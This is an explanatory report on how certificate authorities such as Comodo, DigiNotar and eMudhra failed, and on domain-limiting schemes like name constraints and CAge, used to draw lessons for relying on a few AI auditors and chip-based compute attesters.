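# What the failures of certificate authorities imply for relying on a few AI auditors and compute attesters

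## What certificate authorities, AI auditors and compute attesters vouch for

A certificate authority (CA) is an organisation that vouches that a particular cryptographic key belongs to a particular domain name, by signing a small file called a digital certificate. Web browsers accept these certificates as evidence that they have reached the right server, and nearly all secure traffic on the web depends on them. Users have no practical way to check who runs a server, so they rely on the CA.

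AI governance may come to depend on similar arrangements. Outsiders cannot see inside an AI company or a data centre, so researchers have proposed that independent auditors examine the developers of the most capable systems, and that AI chips produce signed reports of the software they run. Regulators, insurers and foreign governments would then depend on a few vouchers (bodies whose word others accept). CAs are a useful precedent because they have vouched for strangers at enormous scale for years and have sometimes failed badly.

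### One HTTPS connection

HTTPS, the protocol browsers use to fetch web pages securely, encrypts what the user sends. It also lets the browser verify the server's identity, as *How EFF and Certbot Are Working to Protect Websites* (Portnoy and Warren, 2026) explains. Without that verification, encryption gives little protection, because a user could send an encrypted password to a thief's server.

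The protocol uses pairs of keys. The owner keeps a private key secret and publishes the matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check a signature made with the private key, but cannot feasibly work out the private key from the public one. Srivastava, Grindal and Mueller, in *Web PKI and the Private Governance of Trust on the Internet*, call encryption the easy part, because the two parties only need a common standard. They also need a third party to confirm whose public key it is.

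Suppose that a customer types in the address of a bank.

1. The bank's server sends its certificate, which contains the domain name, the server's public key, the dates between which the certificate is valid, and the issuing CA's signature. The server sends the issuer's own certificate along with it.
2. The browser compares the domain name with the address that the customer typed, and the dates with today's date.
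3. The browser checks the signature on the bank's certificate against the issuer's public key. The issuer is normally an intermediate CA, a signing certificate that a CA keeps for everyday work.
4. The browser checks the signature on the intermediate's certificate against the public key of a root CA.
5. The browser looks for that root in its root store, the list of CAs that came with the browser or the operating system. If the root is missing, the customer gets a warning.
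6. The server proves that it holds the private key belonging to the certificate, and the two sides agree on a secret with which they encrypt everything that follows.

The chain of trust is the series of signatures from site to intermediate to root. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026), which models these checks formally, describes the standard system as one that "puts unverifiable trust into the CAs". A root CA, for example, signs its own certificate, so that signature is no evidence that the root deserves trust. The root is trusted because a root program, the team that maintains a root store, decided to list it. Apple, Microsoft, Mozilla and Google run the main root programs. In *Analysis of the HTTPS Certificate Ecosystem* (2013), Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues counted 348 roots across the Microsoft, Apple and Mozilla stores, including 125 that appeared only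 in Microsoft's. These differences had little practical effect, since 99.4% of the site certificates that any of the browsers accepted were valid in all of them.

Intermediates exist partly for safety. A CA can keep its root key offline and sign with the intermediate, so a thief who gets into the everyday systems does not get the root key. A CA can also delegate by giving another organisation an intermediate of its own, usually with all the signing power of the root.

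In security engineering, the relying party is whoever acts on a voucher's word. On the web this is the browser, acting for a customer who has probably never heard of the CA. The certificate also assures the customer of less than the padlock icon might suggest. For the most basic type of certificate, the CA checks only that the applicant controls the domain, so a fraudster who registers a misspelled version of the bank's address can get a correctly issued certificate for it.

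None of the six steps tests whether this CA is the right one for this bank. By default, any CA whose chain ends in the root store may sign for any domain in the world. Durumeric and colleagues noted that a certificate for Google's domain from a German university was technically as good as one from Google itself, provided that both organisations held a trusted signing certificate. The scope of a voucher is the set of parties or claims for which others accept its word, and a CA's scope is unlimited unless somebody restricts it. In March 2013, only seven of 1,832 valid signing certificates carried any restriction on domains. Kasten, Wustrow and Halderman (2013), in *CAge*, objected that unlimited scope violates the principle of least privilege, which says that each part of a system should have only the powers its job requires.

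### The two AI counterparts

An AI auditor examines a developer and issues an opinion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines the work as third-party verification of a developer's claims about safety and security, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep access to non-public information. "Frontier" here means general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. The opinion covers the company as well as its models: how it guards against misuse, how its systems behave when nobody intends harm, how it protects its model files from theft, and how it makes decisions about safety. All this is much more complicated than a domain name, and an auditor cannot give a plain yes or no, so the paper proposes four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At the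 highest, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but the paper judges the top two levels not yet feasible. It also warns that a sound conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their systems.

A compute attester vouches for something much closer to what a CA vouches for. The basic tool is a trusted execution environment, a region of a processor that the hardware seals off from the machine's operating system and, ideally, from its owner. When software starts inside it, the hardware computes a measurement, a short fingerprint of the code and its settings, and signs a report containing this fingerprint. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) lists three checks for the relying party: that the signature leads back to the manufacturer through a chain of certificates, that the fingerprint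 matches software the relying party approves of, and that the report contains a fresh random number it supplied, so that nobody can replay an old report.

The technical design also resembles the web's. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), each NVIDIA chip with this feature has an identity key fused into the hardware, and a chain of five certificates links the chip's report to a root certificate that is self-signed, like a web root.

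In this report, a compute attester is the party whose key or service backs the confirmation, since that is the party whose failure would matter. The technical literature, including *TrustMee* (2026), uses "attester" for the machine that produces the evidence and "verifier" for the separate entity that checks the evidence and signs a result for the relying party. At present, the compute attester is mostly the chip maker. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that the hardware vendor typically approves which software may run, and suggests that where governments do not trust the vendor, it may be feasible to transfer this power to a verifier of their choosing.

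An attestation report is evidence that a genuine chip started a known piece of software. It doesn't show whether the software is safe, or whether the operator has a second data centre that reports to nobody. Coverage is still growing. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) named the lack of support for several chips working together as the central limitation, because developers train frontier models on hundreds or thousands of chips. By August, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) described systems that encrypt the links between chips and let a remote party verify the whole arrangement, though one such system is still far smaller than a training cluster.

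Certificates and attestation reports both rely on the assumption that nobody can forge their signatures, which is less safe than it was. *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a December 2026 notice from the US National Security Agency that refers to recent discoveries affecting the security of some systems in current use.

### Who relies and who pays

| | Certificate authority | AI auditor | Compute attester |
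|---|---|---|---|
| Party vouched for | Operator of a website | Developer of an AI system | Operator of the machine |
| Claim | This key belongs to this domain | The developer's safety and security claims hold up, to a stated level of confidence | Genuine hardware started this software |
| Who relies | Browsers, for their users | Users, policymakers, investors, insurers | Remote customers; potentially regulators and treaty partners |
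| Who pays | The site operator, or sponsors and donors | Typically the developer | Presumably the buyer of the hardware, in its price |

The bottom row matters most. A certificate could once cost a website thousands of dollars. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit CA funded by sponsorship and donations, now gives free certificates to more than 700 million websites. Either way, the website's visitors pay the CA nothing and have no contract with it. This gives the CA less incentive to be dishonest than one might expect, because an honest bank wants its certificate to be accurate. The danger comes from a stranger who asks a CA for a certificate in the bank's name, or breaks into a CA to get one.

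The company that pays an AI auditor may itself want a wrong answer. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on payment models that would make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, and for standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping around for a friendly auditor. Compute attestation seems to fall between certificate authorities and AI auditors. A chip maker has no obvious reason to lie about what software a customer runs, but it sells chips to the operators a regulator would want to check, and it answers to its home government.

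### Two kinds of single point of failure

People use "single point of failure" for two different problems, and the remedies for them can pull in opposite directions.

In a weakest-link failure, harm follows when any one of several vouchers fails, because relying parties accept each of them for everything. In October 2026, for example, it emerged that outsiders could recover the private keys of eight intermediates belonging to eMudhra, a CA with a small fraction of the market. According to *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), whoever held any one of the eight keys "could impersonate any website or service". This included websites that had never dealt with eMudhra.

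In a dependence failure, so much depends on one voucher that losing or removing it causes harm in itself. A mild case occurred on 8 May 2026, when Let's Encrypt discovered that some of its intermediate certificates lacked a field that the rules had required since the previous June. It stopped all issuance at 18:37 UTC and resumed at 21:03, according to the updates in Pingoru's *Let's Encrypt incident* (2026). No key had been stolen, and Let's Encrypt told site owners in *2026.05.08 Gen Y Cross-Certified Subordinate CAs missing serverAuth EKU* (2026) that their existing certificates still complied with the rules. But Cloudflare, a large network company, warned its customers in *Certificate Issuance through Let's Encrypt unavailable* that new certificates and renewals from Let's Encrypt might be late or fail, while those from other CAs were unaffected. This stoppage was an inconvenience, but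 one lasting several months would have taken site after site out of service as their certificates expired.

How many sites? W3Techs' *Market share quarterly trends for SSL certificate authorities* (2026) put Let's Encrypt at 67.4% of the market on 28 May 2026, with GlobalSign at 21.1% and Sectigo at 5.4%. (The same series has Let's Encrypt leaping from 9.2% to 53.5% in the first half of 2024, which looks more like a change in counting than a change in the market, so the trend is less reliable than the current ranking.)

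### Many authorities, few issuers

The web's trouble was that it had so many CAs, each able to issue certificates for any domain, even though a few CAs issued most of the certificates. The history of CAs is therefore mostly not a warning against trusting too few bodies.

In 2013, Durumeric and colleagues traced the 1,832 signing certificates to 683 organisations in 57 countries. More than 80% of these organisations were not in the business of selling certificates. They included libraries, museums, banks and a religious institution. One German research network had given 311 of them the power to sign certificates. Three companies accounted for 75% of the trusted certificates on websites. Kasten and colleagues, using an earlier scan, found that 20 CAs had signed over 80% of valid certificates, although more than 1,200 could sign for any domain. Most CAs therefore provided very little service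 but added as much risk as the large ones. DigiNotar, the Dutch CA from which an intruder obtained a certificate for Google's domains in 2011, was one of the small ones.

If each of *n* vouchers has the same probability *p* of a serious break-in during a year, and the break-ins are independent, the probability of at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is one in a thousand, a figure chosen only for illustration, this probability is about 49% with 683 organisations and about 0.5% with five. Under unlimited scope, a single break-in exposes every site on the web, so cutting the number of vouchers helps a great deal. If scope were limited so that browsers accepted each CA only for its own customers, break-ins would be just as frequent, but each would expose only those customers.

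The number of vouchers affects dependence differently. If *n* vouchers share the customers equally, the average share of customers who lose their voucher each year is *p*, whatever *n* is, but each failure affects a larger share when there are fewer vouchers. With 683 vouchers, one failure affects about 0.15% of customers, and with five it affects 20%. This matters because relying parties hesitate to drop a voucher that so many others need. In the 2013 data, one intermediate certificate had signed 26% of the HTTPS certificates then valid. If its key had leaked, browser makers would have had to choose between leaving everyone exposed and showing warnings on about a quarter of secure sites.

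Unlike CAs, AI auditors and compute attesters will probably be few, which makes a weakest-link failure less likely but doesn't rule it out. If a regulator accepts any approved auditor's opinion on any developer, the most lenient auditor sets the standard, and the developer, rather than an intruder, chooses the weak link. Every chip from a given maker relies on that maker's root key. The regulator's dependence on a few auditors looks like the harder problem from the outset, because a regulator with only three cannot easily dismiss one. Would a small set of auditors and attesters have the same weakness as the CAs, or mainly the opposite one? And would it help if each one could vouch only for named parties?

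## How certificate authorities were compromised

Whether AI auditors and attesters would share the weakness of certificate authorities depends partly on how those authorities failed. At Comodo, an attacker abused a partner's right to order certificates. At DigiNotar, an intruder took over the signing servers, and eMudhra made keys that anyone could guess. In each case, a forged certificate would have a mathematically valid signature, so it would pass the browser's checks.

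An attacker with a forged certificate must also get between the victim and the real website, for example by running the victim's Wi-Fi network or corrupting the system that translates domain names into network addresses. This is hard to do to the whole world, but fairly easy for a government to do to its own population.

### Comodo and the partner's account

In 2011 Comodo was a large CA that let partners act as registration authorities (RAs). An RA checks applicants and passes approved requests to the CA, which signs them. The RA has no signing key, but it has an account on the CA's ordering system, and the CA treats a request from that account as already checked.

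In March 2011 an attacker got into one such reseller's account. Google's *Certificate Blocklist*, a set of notes on the certificates that Chrome refuses, attributes the incident to a compromised partner registration authority and reports nine misissued certificates. The targets included login pages at Google, Yahoo, Skype and Microsoft.

The attacker did not need to break into Comodo's signing systems, because they automatically signed requests from approved accounts. Even perfect protection of Comodo's keys would not have stopped the attack. A CA whose resellers can each order a certificate for any domain therefore has its own weakest-link problem.

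Comodo noticed within hours and revoked the nine certificates, which limited the damage. Browser makers could also block those certificates without disrupting Comodo's legitimate customers. But AI auditing could easily reproduce the underlying arrangement. An audit body that puts its name on subcontractors' test results without repeating any of the tests is only as reliable as its least careful subcontractor.

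### DigiNotar's signing servers

DigiNotar began in 1998 as a collaboration of Dutch notaries. It issued certificates for websites, for Dutch government services, and for electronic signatures with the legal force of handwritten ones. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), a report by the Dutch security firm Fox-IT, reconstructs the break-in using about 400 disk images from 265 systems.

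DigiNotar had divided its network into 24 segments. The eight servers that ran its CAs stood in a physically secured room, in a segment with no direct connection to the internet. These defences were respectable on paper, but the firewall between the segments had many exceptions.

The intruder got into DigiNotar's public web servers on 17 June 2011 and used them to move files in and out. Over the next twelve days the intruder took over machines in the office network. On 1 July the intruder reached the CA servers by tunnelling a connection through machines already under the intruder's control, and could then operate the CA servers through a remote desktop. The intruder first tried to sign certificates on 2 July and first succeeded on 10 July.

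DigiNotar kept its private keys in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that signs with a key without releasing it, and staff had to activate each key with a smartcard. This should have been one more obstacle for the attacker. However, the logs of some servers contained automatically generated revocation lists, which a CA also has to sign, so the keys used to sign them must have been active. DigiNotar could not produce records of when its staff had used the smartcards. It reported that the card for one CA, which served retail payments, had been in a vault throughout.

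Hoogstraaten and colleagues identified 531 rogue certificates but consider the list incomplete. The CA servers stored their logs on their own disks, where an intruder with full administrative rights could alter them, and the investigators found signs of tampering. They also found serial numbers that matched nothing in DigiNotar's official records, including some on the server that issued government certificates. The CA software may also have been able to produce a certificate identical to a legitimate one except for its key. Nobody could therefore rely on any certificate from the affected CAs, old or new.

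The investigators found a signature in one of the intruder's scripts that had also turned up after the Comodo breach. Signatures can be copied, so this doesn't prove that one person carried out both attacks. If one person did, the attacks illustrate weakest-link failure, because after losing access to a large CA in March, the attacker found a small one whose certificates browsers accepted just as readily.

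### Forty days of silence

DigiNotar detected the break-in on 19 July, nine days after the intruder issued the first rogue certificate. It revoked the rogue certificates it knew about and hired a security company, but did not tell the public or the browser makers. On 22 July, machines inside its network were still contacting an address probably linked to the intruder, but by the end of the month DigiNotar believed it had contained the intrusion.

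DigiNotar had missed a fraudulent wildcard certificate for google.com, which covered Google's subdomains, including the one for Gmail. For weeks, someone used it to intercept the traffic of people in Iran. Hoogstraaten and colleagues thought the attacker most likely fed false entries to the servers that look up network addresses, so that browsers connected to the attacker's machine instead of Google's. The attacker could then read the traffic or show a fake login page to collect passwords.

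The number of victims can be estimated only because many browsers query the issuing CA to check whether a certificate has been revoked. During the attack, DigiNotar's own server logged queries about the Google certificate from 298,140 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. (Fox-IT's interim report had put the share above 99%.) A sample of the rest consisted mainly of relays and proxies, which people in Iran may well have been using. The number of people affected is uncertain because several people can share one address and one person can use several. The queries protected none of them, because DigiNotar had not revoked the certificate.

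The certificate became public on 28 August, after a user in Iran got a warning from Chrome, which restricted the CAs it would accept for Google's sites. DigiNotar called in Fox-IT two days later. On 1 September DigiNotar changed the server that answers revocation queries so that browsers that checked it would reject the remaining rogue certificates. On 3 September an operational director acting for the Dutch state took charge. DigiNotar went bankrupt the same month.

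DigiNotar discovered the intrusion forty days before the public did. Much of the harm came after the CA knew that an intruder had been signing certificates. If it had told browser makers in July, they could have stopped accepting its certificates before the large-scale interception in August. A CA sells little besides trust, so its managers could reasonably expect an honest announcement to put it out of business. An AI auditor that discovers a bribed employee or a leak of a client's model files will have much the same reason to keep quiet.

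### eMudhra's one-byte keys

Anyone could recover the private keys of eMudhra's eight intermediate certificate authorities, created in April 2025, without breaking into its systems.

eMudhra used P-384, a standard system based on points on a mathematical curve. Everyone who uses P-384 starts from the same fixed point, *G*. The private key is a whole number, *d*, and the public key is the point *d* × *G*, the result of adding *G* to itself *d* times under the curve's special addition rule.

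This calculation is quick even when *d* is enormous, because one can double repeatedly (2*G*, 4*G*, 8*G* and so on) instead of adding one *G* at a time. Any P-384 key needs fewer than 400 doublings, plus some additions. Working backwards from the public key to *d* is extremely slow, because *d* has roughly 10^115 possible values. The standard shortcut needs about the square root of that number of steps, which would take around 10^38 years at a trillion steps a second.

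All this depends on *d* being random over the whole range. If an attacker knows that *d* is small, they can calculate 1 × *G*, 2 × *G*, 3 × *G* and so on until the result equals the public key in the certificate. Each of eMudhra's keys consisted of 47 zero bytes followed by one nonzero byte. A nonzero byte has 255 possible values, so the search takes at most 255 steps.

Helme (2026), in *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*, ran this search on a laptop and recovered every key in less than a second. The eight numbers were 4, 56, 66, 115, 155, 156, 230 and 237, so counting up to 237 is enough to find them all. The chance that a properly working random number generator would produce even one number this small is about one in 10^113.

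Nothing about the certificates looked wrong because, as Helme points out, the public key for *d* = 4 is a valid point on the curve and passes every structural check. The only way to discover the weakness is to try small values of *d*. This is easy, but few people would think of doing it to a CA that keeps its keys in certified hardware.

eMudhra (2026) described all eight keys as belonging to intermediate CAs for website certificates, but Helme lists two of them as belonging to code-signing CAs, whose certificates identify a program's publisher. A forger could have used those two keys to pass off malicious software as a known company's product on any system that accepted those CAs' certificates.

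### The key ceremony of 30 April 2025

CAs create important keys in a key generation ceremony, a scripted procedure meant to leave a record of every step. *Quick thoughts about the eMudhra incident* (Hochstein, 2026) quotes two explanations of what happened at eMudhra's ceremony, one from a comment in Mozilla's bug tracker and one from eMudhra's reply to questions from Google. Some customers wanted certain data kept in a particular region, a requirement known as data sovereignty, so eMudhra planned to move the new keys from its own hardware to data centres in the United States and Europe. A key is wrapped (encrypted) for transport and unwrapped on arrival, so eMudhra added a rehearsal of both steps to the ceremony.

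1. The HSM generated a sound key for each intermediate.
2. The script wrapped each key, unwrapped it and imported it again.
3. The HSM then held two objects for each CA, under the same label. The participants knew this, but did not understand that the two contained different data. The second was the weak key.
4. Staff used the second object by mistake to prepare a signing request, the file that presents a public key to a CA for certification.
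5. eMudhra's root signed the resulting intermediates, and eMudhra sent the same kind of request to another CA, Sectigo.

The two explanations differ in places. According to the bug comment, a flaw in the code created a second set of keys with "similar" labels, while the reply to Google refers to re-imported objects with identical labels. eMudhra has promised a full root-cause analysis and appointed the accounting firm KPMG as outside reviewer. Neither has published its findings, so it is still unclear why a failed import would produce a one-byte number.

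Staff would have caught the error if they had compared the public key from before wrapping with the one from after unwrapping. The two match if the key survives intact, and a rehearsal is largely meant to check this.

Hochstein notes the irony that customers asked for regional keys to improve their security and a test introduced the fault. An approved change had also made the ceremony less standard than usual. The same fault in a chip maker's root key would let anyone sign an attestation report for hardware that does not exist.

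An early clue seems to have come on 5 June 2025, when Sectigo told eMudhra that it had found a problem with the revocation lists of six eMudhra intermediates. According to a record kept by Mozilla (2025), eMudhra had signed the lists using the wrong key configuration, so software could not verify them. Mozilla's later record of the compromise, *eMudhra* (2026), links to this incident.

If the six were the six website intermediates with weak keys, the error makes sense, because a list signed with the strong original key would fail against a certificate that contained the weak public key. eMudhra would then have repaired the lists by signing them with the weak keys, the only ones that would match the certificates. This is an inference from the two records, and eMudhra has not confirmed it. If it is correct, staff encountered the mismatch five weeks after the ceremony and treated it as a configuration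 problem.

### Sectigo's signature

In May 2025 Sectigo cross-signed all eight eMudhra intermediates. A cross-signature is a second certificate for the same key, issued under a different CA's root. CAs commonly buy and sell cross-signatures so that software that trusts only the second CA's root will also accept the first CA's certificates. Sectigo's cross-signatures therefore gave software around the world a second basis for trusting eMudhra's keys.

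Sectigo, the later name of Comodo's certificate business, had presumably learned a good deal about partners since 2011, but its checks were unlikely to catch this fault. A signing request carries a signature to show that the applicant holds the private key, and a private key of 4 easily produces such a signature. eMudhra did hold the keys, but they were so easy to guess that, in effect, everyone else held them too.

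Each key had two certificates, so there were 16 to deal with. A computer with eMudhra's root removed from its trust list could still have accepted a forged certificate that led back to Sectigo's root. The test page at *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise*, the website set up to disclose the problem, therefore checks both routes. The choice is harder with software that cannot block a single intermediate, because removing a root also affects the legitimate websites that depend on it.

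Cross-signing makes a list of approved certificate authorities misleading, because a relying party may think it has accepted five authorities when one of them has extended its approval to a sixth. AI audit regimes could have the same problem if a regulator automatically recognised foreign audit bodies approved by another country's regulator. The relying party would then need to know about every such recognition to withdraw completely from a failed body.

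### Seventeen months exposed, three hours to block

A researcher who goes by Wayne found the weakness, reportedly with the help of AI tools. To prove it, Wayne signed the message "We have a problem here" with each of the eight private keys and sent the results to the root programs on 17 October 2026.

According to Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026), its root program received the report at 18:05 UTC. It blocked the public keys, so the block covered every certificate for those keys, whoever had signed it. Mozilla received the report at 20:06 and completed its block in Firefox at 22:59, according to Jackson's *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*. eMudhra revoked the eight intermediates the next day. Apple blocked them on 19 October and Microsoft on 20 October.

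The root programs also kept the matter quiet at first, with good reason, because anyone who heard that the keys were weak could have recovered them immediately. Maintainers of other trust lists learned of the problem on 19 October and the public on 20 October. The main browsers had blocked the keys by then, so this silence was very different from DigiNotar's.

Until that Saturday, anyone could have recovered the keys for more than 17 months. An attacker could download a public certificate, recover its private key and sign forgeries without leaving a trace on any eMudhra system. When a key is stolen, investigators can look for the thief and the date of the theft, but here no theft was needed. eMudhra was probably right that nobody had broken into its infrastructure, but users could learn very little from this about their own risk.

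Users of Chrome, Firefox, Edge and Safari were probably safe, because these browsers require evidence that a certificate appears in public logs, and the logs contained no certificates from these intermediates. eMudhra had not issued any itself and had put only one of the eight into production.

Other software was more exposed. Helme names command-line tools such as curl and git, and programming languages such as Python, Java and Go. With default settings, most such programs trust a list of CAs stored on disk and check neither the public logs nor whether a CA has revoked a certificate, so eMudhra's revocation did not protect them. Many installers also download a program over HTTPS and run it without checking its signature, so a forged certificate could have let an attacker run code on the machine. Systems that build and publish software were especially attractive targets because they often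 hold passwords and signing keys. More than a dozen projects had to release new versions, including Ubuntu, Debian, Go and Node.js.

In its statement on the incident, eMudhra reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the keys before disclosure. Hindustan Times' *Centre orders probe as Bengaluru firm eMudhra's key-making error leaves holes* (2026) likewise found no sign of misuse as of 21 October, when the Indian government ordered an investigation. But it is unclear where such evidence would have come from for software that ignores the public logs.

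Cloudflare's *4 real?* (2026), published on 30 October, describes evidence of attempted exploitation after disclosure and notes that part of the internet was still exposed. A summary of that post, AiSeek's *Cloudflare logged about 22,000 TLS handshake attempts using eight weak eMudhra keys* (2026), reports that these attempts occurred in a single week. A handshake is the opening exchange of an encrypted connection. Some of the attempts may well have come from curious engineers, so not all of them were necessarily attacks. In about 160 of the 22,000 attempts, the name in the certificate did not match the name of the site requested.

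### From eight bad keys to no certificate business

eMudhra at first stated that, to the best of its knowledge, the flawed process had produced no other roots or intermediates. On 20 October Mozilla removed the eMudhra root above the eight intermediates from its trust list, and Google announced that it would do the same. A second eMudhra root remained trusted for the time being.

Within days, eMudhra decided to leave the certificate business. Greig (2026) reported the decision on 22 October in *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident* and described the company as one of very few Indian root CAs that the major browsers trusted. eMudhra's electronic signature business continues.

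eMudhra's answers about how it had handled its other keys did not satisfy the root programs. In *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2026), Google's Chrome Root Program said that eMudhra had not convincingly shown that the risk was limited to the known weak keys, and announced that it would phase out the remaining root. Chrome and Firefox set 16 November as the last date for new certificates under that root, and Apple planned to drop the root on 30 November.

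In November eMudhra revoked eight more intermediate certificates. According to Krčmář's *eMudhra zneplatnila dalších osm mezilehlých certifikátů*, it did so because the investigation could not document that staff had handled the private keys safely when creating them. iTnews' *eMudhra fiasco widens* (2026) reported that Microsoft was withdrawing its trust as well.

Nobody seems to have shown that these additional keys were weak, but eMudhra had to give them up because it could not show that they were sound. This is a reasonable standard for an organization that vouches for others so that people don't have to check for themselves. DigiNotar was similarly unable to establish from its logs which certificates were real. eMudhra's intermediates had passed two independent audit cycles in the meantime, although a search of 255 steps would have exposed them.

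### What each failure required of the attacker

DigiNotar was by far the hardest of the three to attack. The intruder took more than three weeks to get from a web server to a signed certificate. Because the keys stayed inside the HSM, the intruder had to sign certificates on DigiNotar's own machines, which left traces, and could forge no more once DigiNotar regained control. The Comodo attacker needed only a partner's account, but still had to send every request through Comodo, where somebody could notice it. eMudhra's keys required the least effort, and the company had no opportunity to see anything happen.

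| Failure type | Case | What an attacker needed to get a certificate | Who noticed, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated partner | Comodo, 2011 | Access to one reseller's account | Comodo, within hours |
| Intrusion | DigiNotar, 2011 | Control of a CA server, and a signing key that staff had left active | DigiNotar, nine days after the first rogue certificate; the public, 40 days later |
| Bad key generation | eMudhra, 2026 | A public certificate and at most 255 trials | An outside researcher, after more than 17 months |

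## Limiting which authority may vouch for which domain

DigiNotar's intruder could impersonate Google only because browsers accepted a small Dutch CA's certificates for an American company's domain. Engineers have tried several ways of limiting which CA may sign for which domain. The methods differ in who sets the limit and who enforces it. Enforcement matters more, because an intruder who controls a CA's servers can skip any check the CA was supposed to make. A limit therefore restrains a compromised CA only if somebody else enforces it, in practice the browser or other client software.

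### Name constraints

A CA's certificate can include a field called name constraints, which lists the domains that the CA may or may not sign for. Whoever signs the certificate writes this field. For an intermediate CA, the signer is the CA above it.

Suppose an intermediate CA's certificate permits only names ending in .nl, and an intruder uses that CA to sign a certificate for google.com. The signature is valid, but the browser checks the site's name against the constraints in every CA certificate in the chain, so it rejects the certificate. The intruder can't edit the constraint, because any change would break the signature of the CA above. Creating another intermediate further down doesn't help either, since the browser would still apply the original constraint.

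Name constraints therefore limit even a compromised CA. If DigiNotar's signing certificates had been limited to .nl domains, the intruder could still have forged certificates for Dutch government sites, but not for Gmail.

Yet hardly any CA used these constraints in 2013. Kasten and colleagues blamed practical obstacles: browser makers have no direct authority over intermediates, root certificates last for many years, and a CA that adopts constraints has to replace its customers' existing certificates. CAs that sell worldwide probably also had little commercial reason to limit whom they could sell to.

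### Limits imposed by browser makers

A browser maker can restrict a CA to certain domains without the CA's cooperation, by writing the limit into the browser's code. Google did this in 2013 with ANSSI, the French national cybersecurity agency, which ran a CA for the French state.

On 3 December 2013, Google learned of unauthorised certificates for several of its domains. Google's *Further improving digital certificate security* (2013) traced them to an intermediate certificate authority under ANSSI's root. ANSSI found that a commercial device had used the intermediate to inspect encrypted traffic on a private network, with the knowledge of its users. Google blocked the intermediate immediately. On 12 December it announced that a future version of Chrome would accept ANSSI's certificates only for .fr and the domains of 12 French territories, such as .gp for Guadeloupe and .nc for New Caledonia.

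This limit suited a CA whose legitimate customers were French public bodies, but its protection was far from complete. It would not have stopped another stray ANSSI intermediate from signing a certificate for google.fr, which Google also operates.

Some people wanted ANSSI removed altogether. In *Revoking Trust in one ANSSI Certificate*, a Mozilla policy forum thread opened by Wilson (2013), Jan Schejbal pointed out that the forged certificates' chain ran through four unconstrained intermediates and that ANSSI had asked browsers to block only the last. Mozilla's newer policy required CAs either to constrain such intermediates technically or to disclose them and have them audited. ANSSI had told Mozilla it did not expect to comply fully until around the end of 2015.

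Another participant, Brian Smith, asked which public websites relied on ANSSI's root at all, having heard that most French government sites used a different CA. The answer mattered because the main advantage of confining a CA over removing it is that its legitimate customers stay online. If it has very few customers, removal is simpler and safer.

In July 2014 Google took a similar step with India's Controller of Certifying Authorities (CCA), the government body at the top of India's certificate hierarchy. An organisation under the CCA had issued unauthorised certificates for Google domains, so Chrome limited the CCA to a short list of Indian domains, including the government's.

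Root programs still reserve this power. In May 2025 Google announced that Chrome would stop accepting new certificates from several roots because it had lost confidence in their owners. Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2025) warned that these owners might also face name constraints if they broke the rules before their removal. But root programs impose this kind of limit only after a CA has failed.

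### Inferring limits from past behaviour

CAge, a system that Kasten and colleagues proposed in 2013, would have limited every CA in advance, based on the top-level domains (TLDs) it had signed for. A TLD is the last part of a domain name, such as .com or .uk. If a CA had only ever signed for sites in .de, the browser would treat its certificate for a .com site as suspicious.

The proposal made sense only if most CAs kept to a few TLDs, and a scan of the internet's HTTPS servers showed that they did. Of the 1,207 CAs that could sign for any domain, 65.8% had signed in at most one TLD, and 89% had signed in fewer than ten. Although .com accounted for 51% of all signed domains, 787 of the CAs had never signed for a .com site. More than 200 CAs belonged to German universities and research institutions. Companies such as Ford, Disney and Wells Fargo also had CAs, which they generally used for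 a few of their own domains.

CAge would have worked as follows:

1. The browser maker scans public servers and records the TLDs in which each CA has signed.
2. It turns each record into a rule. In the basic version, a CA may sign in a TLD if it has signed there at least once before.
3. On each visit, the browser compares the site's domain with the rule for the intermediate that signed the certificate.
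4. If the domain falls outside the rule, the browser warns the user that an unusual source has certified the site, and offers to report the certificate to the browser maker.

To measure the benefit, Kasten and colleagues defined the attack surface as a sum over all CAs:

attack surface = Σ domains(*c*), for every CA *c*

Here domains(*c*) is the number of existing, validly certified domains for which browsers would accept a certificate signed by *c*. Without limits, domains(*c*) for every CA is the total number of existing, validly certified domains.

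A hypothetical web has four CAs and 100 secure domains (60 in .com, 30 in .de and 10 in .nl). A large commercial CA has signed many certificates in all three TLDs, a German university has signed only in .de, and a small Dutch CA has signed several in .nl and one in .com. The fourth CA has never signed a certificate for a site. The last column applies a stricter rule, under which a CA must have signed for more than one domain in a TLD before browsers accept its certificates there, with an exception for the Dutch CA's single .com customer.

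| CA | No limits | Basic rule | More than one domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large commercial CA | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| German university | 100 | 30 | 30 |
| Small Dutch CA | 100 | 70 | 11 |
| Dormant CA | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Attack surface | 400 | 200 | 141 |

The basic rule halves the attack surface, and the stricter rule cuts it by about 65%. All of the extra reduction comes from the Dutch CA, which had gained authority to vouch for 60 .com domains by serving one of them, while the large CA is as dangerous as before.

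On the real data, the basic rule reduced the attack surface by 75%. Requiring a CA to have signed for more than 25 domains in a TLD reduced it by 89%.

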